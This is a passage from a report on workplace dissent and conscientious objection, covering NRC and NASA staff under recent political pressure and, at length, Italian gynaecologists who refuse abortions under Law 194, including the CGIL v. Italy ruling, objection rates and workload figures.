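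Engineering is also a recognised profession with codes of ethics that put public safety first. An engineer can say that her profession requires her to object, so her objection sounds less like a personal preference or a lack of commitment. AI research has no equivalent licence or widely accepted code. This difference is easy to exaggerate, because many engineers in American industry don't need a licence, and Boisjoly's profession didn't protect him from his employer. He worked for a private company with a launch date to meet, so his position was much closer to an AI researcher's than Peck's was.

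### Dissent in 2025 and 2026

The NRC's 2023 directive appears to still be in force, but the pressures on staff have grown. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to reorganise, cut staff and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The following month he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson. A reviewer who files a non-concurrence near the end of the 18 months could now make the agency miss a deadline set by the president, so her manager has more reason to resent the filing.

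Some of the protections that federal staff have and lab staff lack have also weakened. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general across the government and ordered agencies to move some policy-related jobs into a category that makes dismissal easier. It is unclear how many technical staff at the NRC or NASA the job change will affect.

In July 2025 several hundred current and former NASA employees published the *Voyager Declaration*, an open letter against budget and staff cuts. They also objected to changing NASA's system of technical authorities for any reason other than safety, and warned that a culture of silence was returning. Many signed anonymously. They had reason to worry, because the Environmental Protection Agency had put about 140 employees on leave that month after they signed a similar declaration.

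NASA's own investigation of the 2024 test flight of Starliner, Boeing's crew capsule, supports part of that worry. The capsule's thrusters had failed on the way to the space station. The investigation was published in February 2026, and Jared Isaacman, who by then ran the agency, wrote that arguments over how to bring the two astronauts home had descended into unprofessional conduct. But NASA eventually chose the more cautious option and brought them back on another company's spacecraft.

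## Doctors who refuse abortions in Italian hospitals

Most gynaecologists in Italian hospitals refuse to perform abortions, whereas formal dissenters at NASA and the NRC are a small minority. The complaints about workload and stalled careers in these hospitals come mainly from the doctors who don't refuse.

*Conscientious objection* means refusing a task on moral or religious grounds while staying in the job. Italy's 1978 abortion law, Law 194, gives health staff this right. Staff at Google DeepMind have demanded a similar right to refuse projects, but the Italian right covers a single, clearly defined task.

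### How a doctor registers an objection

The European Committee of Social Rights' *Confederazione Generale Italiana del Lavoro (CGIL) v. Italy* (2016) quotes the relevant article of the law in full. To object, a doctor sends a declaration to the provincial medical officer and, if she works in a hospital, to its medical director. She has a month to do this after qualifying or after starting a job somewhere that provides abortions. She can object later, but her objection then takes effect a month after she declares it. She doesn't have to give a reason under the article.

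An objecting doctor can refuse only tasks specifically and necessarily designed to end a pregnancy. She must still look after the patient before and after the abortion, and she can't refuse if her help is essential to save a woman in imminent danger. One objecting doctor who refused to help a woman bleeding heavily after an abortion received a one-year prison sentence, in a case that reached Italy's Supreme Court in 2013.

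A doctor can withdraw her objection at any time. If she takes part in an abortion outside an emergency, the law treats her objection as withdrawn immediately. This keeps doctors from objecting only when it suits them, but it also means that an objector who helps an overworked colleague with abortions for one afternoon loses her status as an objector.

Hospitals must provide abortions no matter how many of their staff object, and the regional government must make sure they do, if necessary by moving staff between hospitals.

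### How many object, and why

The share of gynaecologists who object has fallen in recent years. The Italian government put it at 69.6% in 2015. It was 67% in the 2019 data, according to AOGOI (2021), the association of Italian hospital gynaecologists. The Health Ministry's latest report, *Relazione sullo stato di attuazione della legge* (Ministero della Salute, 2026), gives 60.5% for 2022 and 57.1% for 2023.

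The share of gynaecologists who object to performing abortions varies widely by region. AOGOI reports that in 2022 it was 90.9% in Molise and 81.5% in Sicily, but 31.8% in the province of Trento and 25% in Valle d'Aosta. How the law works in practice can also vary between hospitals in the same province (AOGOI, 2026).

Doctors don't have to give a reason for objecting, so the official figures don't distinguish those who think abortion is wrong from those who would just rather not do it. But belief may not be the only motive. If it were, you might expect gynaecologists, anaesthetists and non-medical staff to object at more similar rates, yet only 35.1% of anaesthetists and 30.9% of non-medical staff objected in 2023. The share of gynaecologists who object also fell by ten points in four years, which is fast for a change in moral convictions.

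Neither hint is conclusive. Gynaecologists usually carry out the abortion themselves, so they may feel more responsible for it than an anaesthetist does. Younger doctors with different views may also have replaced older objectors who retired. Still, some doctors probably object to reduce their workload or help their career, and some testimony in the CGIL case supports this.

### The union's complaint

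In January 2013 CGIL, Italy's largest union, complained to the European Committee of Social Rights, a group of independent experts that monitors compliance with a European treaty on social and labour rights. CGIL argued that widespread conscientious objection harmed both women seeking abortions and the doctors who provided them.

Much of its evidence about the doctors was testimony, some of it collected by LAIGA, an association of gynaecologists who support the application of Law 194. One doctor said almost everyone in the department had declared an objection, which left two gynaecologists and no anaesthetist. The doctor later became the only one performing abortions and couldn't take time off or go to conferences, because "without me the service would close". LAIGA's president wrote that non-objectors sometimes had to do the work of absent assistants or anaesthetists, and that some travelled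 long distances to perform abortions at other hospitals.

Witnesses also testified about careers. When one doctor's assistant was about to compete for a post as head doctor, someone advised him to register an objection. The other two gynaecologists then registered objections too. Another witness said that objectors were favoured in promotion and pay. At San Camillo, a large hospital in Rome, only three of the 30 gynaecologists were non-objectors. One of the three told members of parliament that they had been under continuous attack for four years and constantly had to justify their work.

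The government responded mainly by citing average workloads. It said that non-objecting gynaecologists performed an average of 1.4 abortions a week, and only 4.2 even in Lazio, the region with the highest figure. It also said that it knew of no widespread problem with working conditions and that any doctor who was harassed could go to a labour court. CGIL replied that the official data probably overestimated the number of non-objectors, which would make the average workload look too low.

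The Committee published its decision in April 2016. On the treatment of non-objecting doctors, it found:

| Claim | Finding | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination at work | Violation | 6 to 5 |
| Failure to protect them from harassment | Violation | 7 to 4 |
| Forced labour | No violation | Unanimous |
| Unreasonable working hours | No violation | Unanimous |
| Poor supervision of health and safety | No violation | Unanimous |

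The Committee also held unanimously that Italy had violated women's right to health, because it had not done enough to make abortion services available.

The finding on discrimination depended heavily on the burden of proof. The European Committee of Social Rights holds that this burden shouldn't rest entirely on the complainant in discrimination cases. CGIL had provided testimony and parliamentary motions, and the government had provided almost nothing to contradict them. The majority therefore accepted that non-objectors were disadvantaged in workload, tasks and chances of promotion, and saw no good reason for this.

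Five members dissented. They thought the evidence was largely anecdotal, and that heavy workloads and a lack of career opportunities did not really fall under the article, which they read as covering pay, training, promotion, transfer and dismissal. Their second argument is hard to follow for careers, since their own list includes promotion. But they had a point about the evidence, because nobody had compared the promotions of objectors with those of similar non-objectors. The Committee therefore could not know how large the penalty was, or whether the witnesses were typical.

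The Committee called the doctors' statements about harassment "largely anecdotal" and too weak to establish a violation. It still ruled against Italy because a government has to take preventive steps where harassment is likely, and Italy had shown no sign of having done so.

### Fewer abortions for each doctor

The Committee can't make a hospital change its rota. The average workload has nevertheless fallen a lot, as figures from the Ministero della Salute show:

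| Year | Abortions | Non-objecting gynaecologists | Weekly abortions for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 233,976 | 1,697 | 3.1 |
| 2001 | 132,234 | 1,913 | 1.6 |
| 2014 | 96,578 | 1,408 | 1.6 |
| 2023 | 65,746 | 1,900 | 0.8 |

In 2023, 59.4% of abortions used drugs instead of surgery, up from 52.0% the year before. This shift may make providing abortions easier to fit around a doctor's other duties, and perhaps easier for some doctors to accept.

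The ministry concludes that workloads don't seem to be a particular problem and that any difficulties probably come from how regions organise the service. This is convincing for the country as a whole. If each abortion took a gynaecologist three hours, including appointments (an invented figure), the average non-objector would spend less than two and a half hours a week on them.

But a few doctors perform far more abortions than the average. Molise had one hospital that provided abortions in 2023, and it performed 260, or 5.9 a week for each non-objector, which works out at a single doctor. If each abortion took three hours, she would spend about 18 hours a week on them. The region would have nobody to replace her if she fell ill. In eight of the 349 places that provide abortions, non-objectors averaged more than five a week, and at one in Campania they averaged 8.3.

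The average also counts non-objectors who perform no abortions. Excluding the Marche region, which had no data, there were 196 of them at hospitals that provide abortions, or 10.6% of the non-objectors at those hospitals. Some may have had other duties, while others may have quietly arranged to avoid abortions without registering an objection.

A service that depends on one person can stop when that person leaves. In Matera, in southern Italy, the local health authority's only non-objecting doctor retired at the end of 2020, and women had to travel to Potenza for abortions, according to a letter to the health minister from Radicali Italiani (2023), a party that campaigns for abortion rights. Hospitals can prevent this by borrowing staff. The ministry lists 11 hospitals that performed abortions in 2023 with no non-objecting gynaecologists of their own. Part of the burden then falls on the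 visiting doctors, who have to travel.

At the 2015 hearing the government denied that the number of objectors affected access. It pointed out that in Lazio and Piedmont objections had risen while waiting times fell, and that in Lombardy the opposite had happened. *The impact of gynecologists' conscientious objection on abortion access* (Autorino, Mattioli and Mencarini, 2020) tested this more systematically with several years of data from Italian regions, and found that higher rates of objection were associated with longer waits and more women travelling to another region.

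Their study is better evidence than a few hand-picked regions, but it isn't an experiment. Where an abortion service is badly run, patients might wait longer and doctors might object to avoid working in it. The study also measured what happened to patients, so it can't show whether non-objecting doctors lost promotions. Neither can the ministry's figures, which only count abortions.

### How refusing becomes the easier choice

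Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten gynaecologists at a hospital share 400 abortions a year equally, so each performs 40. If one objects, the others each perform four or five more a year, which they may hardly notice. If eight object, the remaining two perform 200 each. If one of those two then objects, the other has to perform all 400.

Each doctor who objects leaves more abortions to the others, which gives them a stronger reason to object even if they have no moral problem with abortion. A doctor who is willing to perform one a week may not want to spend half her working time on them, especially if her skills in other kinds of surgery suffer. The testimony about a whole department objecting almost at once fits this pattern, though it would also fit if the doctors were all devout Catholics who objected on religious grounds.

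Reputation probably adds to the pressure. In a department where nine out of ten doctors object, colleagues learn very little about a doctor from her objection, as in the signalling example at the start of the report. A doctor who doesn't object stands out, and if her head of department disapproves of abortion, he may think less of her for doing work that the law requires his hospital to provide.

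Being hard to replace helped the nine Google engineers who refused to build the air gap, but it doesn't much protect the doctor who performs abortions. Her threat to stop is weak if her managers would be glad to see the service close, and LAIGA's president told the Committee that non-objectors came under intense pressure to suspend the service. Carrying out the threat would also harm her patients, whom she presumably cares about.

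Work could also pile up on a few people at an AI lab, but the stigma might well fall on those who refuse it. If most engineers declined military projects, the few who accepted would have more of them to do and might lose some friends, but executives who had fought to win the contract would probably be grateful to them. In Italy, doctors who perform abortions seem to get little reward from their superiors.

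### When the objector is in the minority

When few staff object, the strain tends to fall on those who do. Mary Doogan and Connie Wood were Catholic midwives who coordinated a labour ward in Glasgow. They didn't have to carry out abortions, but they also refused to assign that work to other midwives or to supervise and support those who did it. Their employer wouldn't accept this. During the dispute, Doogan was off work with ill health and Wood moved to another job. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the right to object covers only hands-on participation.

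The ruling is hard on a coordinator who feels responsible for whatever she delegates. But if she could refuse to delegate, someone else would have to run part of her ward, and her colleagues would have to take on much more than the procedure itself.

In 2011 twelve nurses sued a public hospital in Newark, New Jersey, saying that managers had pressed them to help with abortion patients despite their religious objections. The hospital said it didn't force anyone to take part. Under a settlement, the nurses kept their posts and would have to help only in an emergency, and only until a willing colleague arrived.

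These are only two disputes, and both reached the courts because informal arrangements had failed. Many hospitals with one or two objectors probably swap shifts. Local numbers matter more than national ones, so an objector in Valle d'Aosta could feel more isolated than a non-objector there.

### Who should carry the burden

The best argument for letting colleagues do some of the objectors' work is that the colleagues usually lose less. A doctor who believes that abortion kills a person would find it terrible to perform one, while a willing colleague gives up an hour or two. The argument weakens with each additional objector. By the hundredth extra abortion, the colleague may have lost the specialty she spent years training for, and she never agreed to take on other people's share.

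Critics of the right to object also point out that nobody has to become a gynaecologist, and that everyone who has entered the field in Italy since 1978 has known that it includes abortion. This seems a bit harsh, because abortion is a small part of the job. Italy had almost six births for every abortion in 2023, and a doctor could reasonably choose the job for the births. But she then has some reason to make up for the abortions she leaves to other doctors.

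In 2013, Italy's Chamber of Deputies passed a motion that put the responsibility on the health service instead. According to the motion, individuals have a right to object, but the service as a whole does not and must provide the care. On this view, hospital managers are at fault if they leave one doctor to do everything. Italy's National Bioethics Committee similarly recommended in 2012 that hospitals consider the balance of objectors and non-objectors when they move and recruit staff, so that neither group has to do all the heavy work.

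Recruiting non-objectors is legally delicate. In 2010 a court ruled that the region of Apulia had acted unconstitutionally by excluding objectors from posts at its family advice centres. The court suggested recruiting equal numbers of objectors and non-objectors instead. In 2017 San Camillo hired two gynaecologists specifically to perform abortions. This kind of hiring immediately helps the existing non-objectors, but it could also confirm the idea that abortion is a job for a separate group.

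Trying to reduce the number of objectors is riskier still. The Constitutional Court ruled on conscientious objection again in March 2026. According to the legal commentary *Rimanendo in punta di piedi, il Giudice costituzionale torna sull'obiezione di coscienza*, the ruling confirms that objection is central to Law 194 and rules out undue pressure on doctors to change their convictions. A bonus for performing abortions might look like that kind of pressure, even if it was meant only to compensate people for work their colleagues avoid.

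Hospitals could also ask objectors to take on other unpopular work, such as extra night shifts. Italy once required something similar of men who refused military service. They had to do civilian service, which lasted eight months longer than military service until the Constitutional Court struck down the extra time in 1989. Law 194 requires nothing from objectors in return. An equal swap would relieve the remaining doctors and give doctors less reason to object for convenience, while sincere objectors would still never have to perform an abortion. The extra work would have to match the work they had given up, because the European Committee of Social Rights considers it discrimination to treat doctors worse either for objecting or for not objecting.
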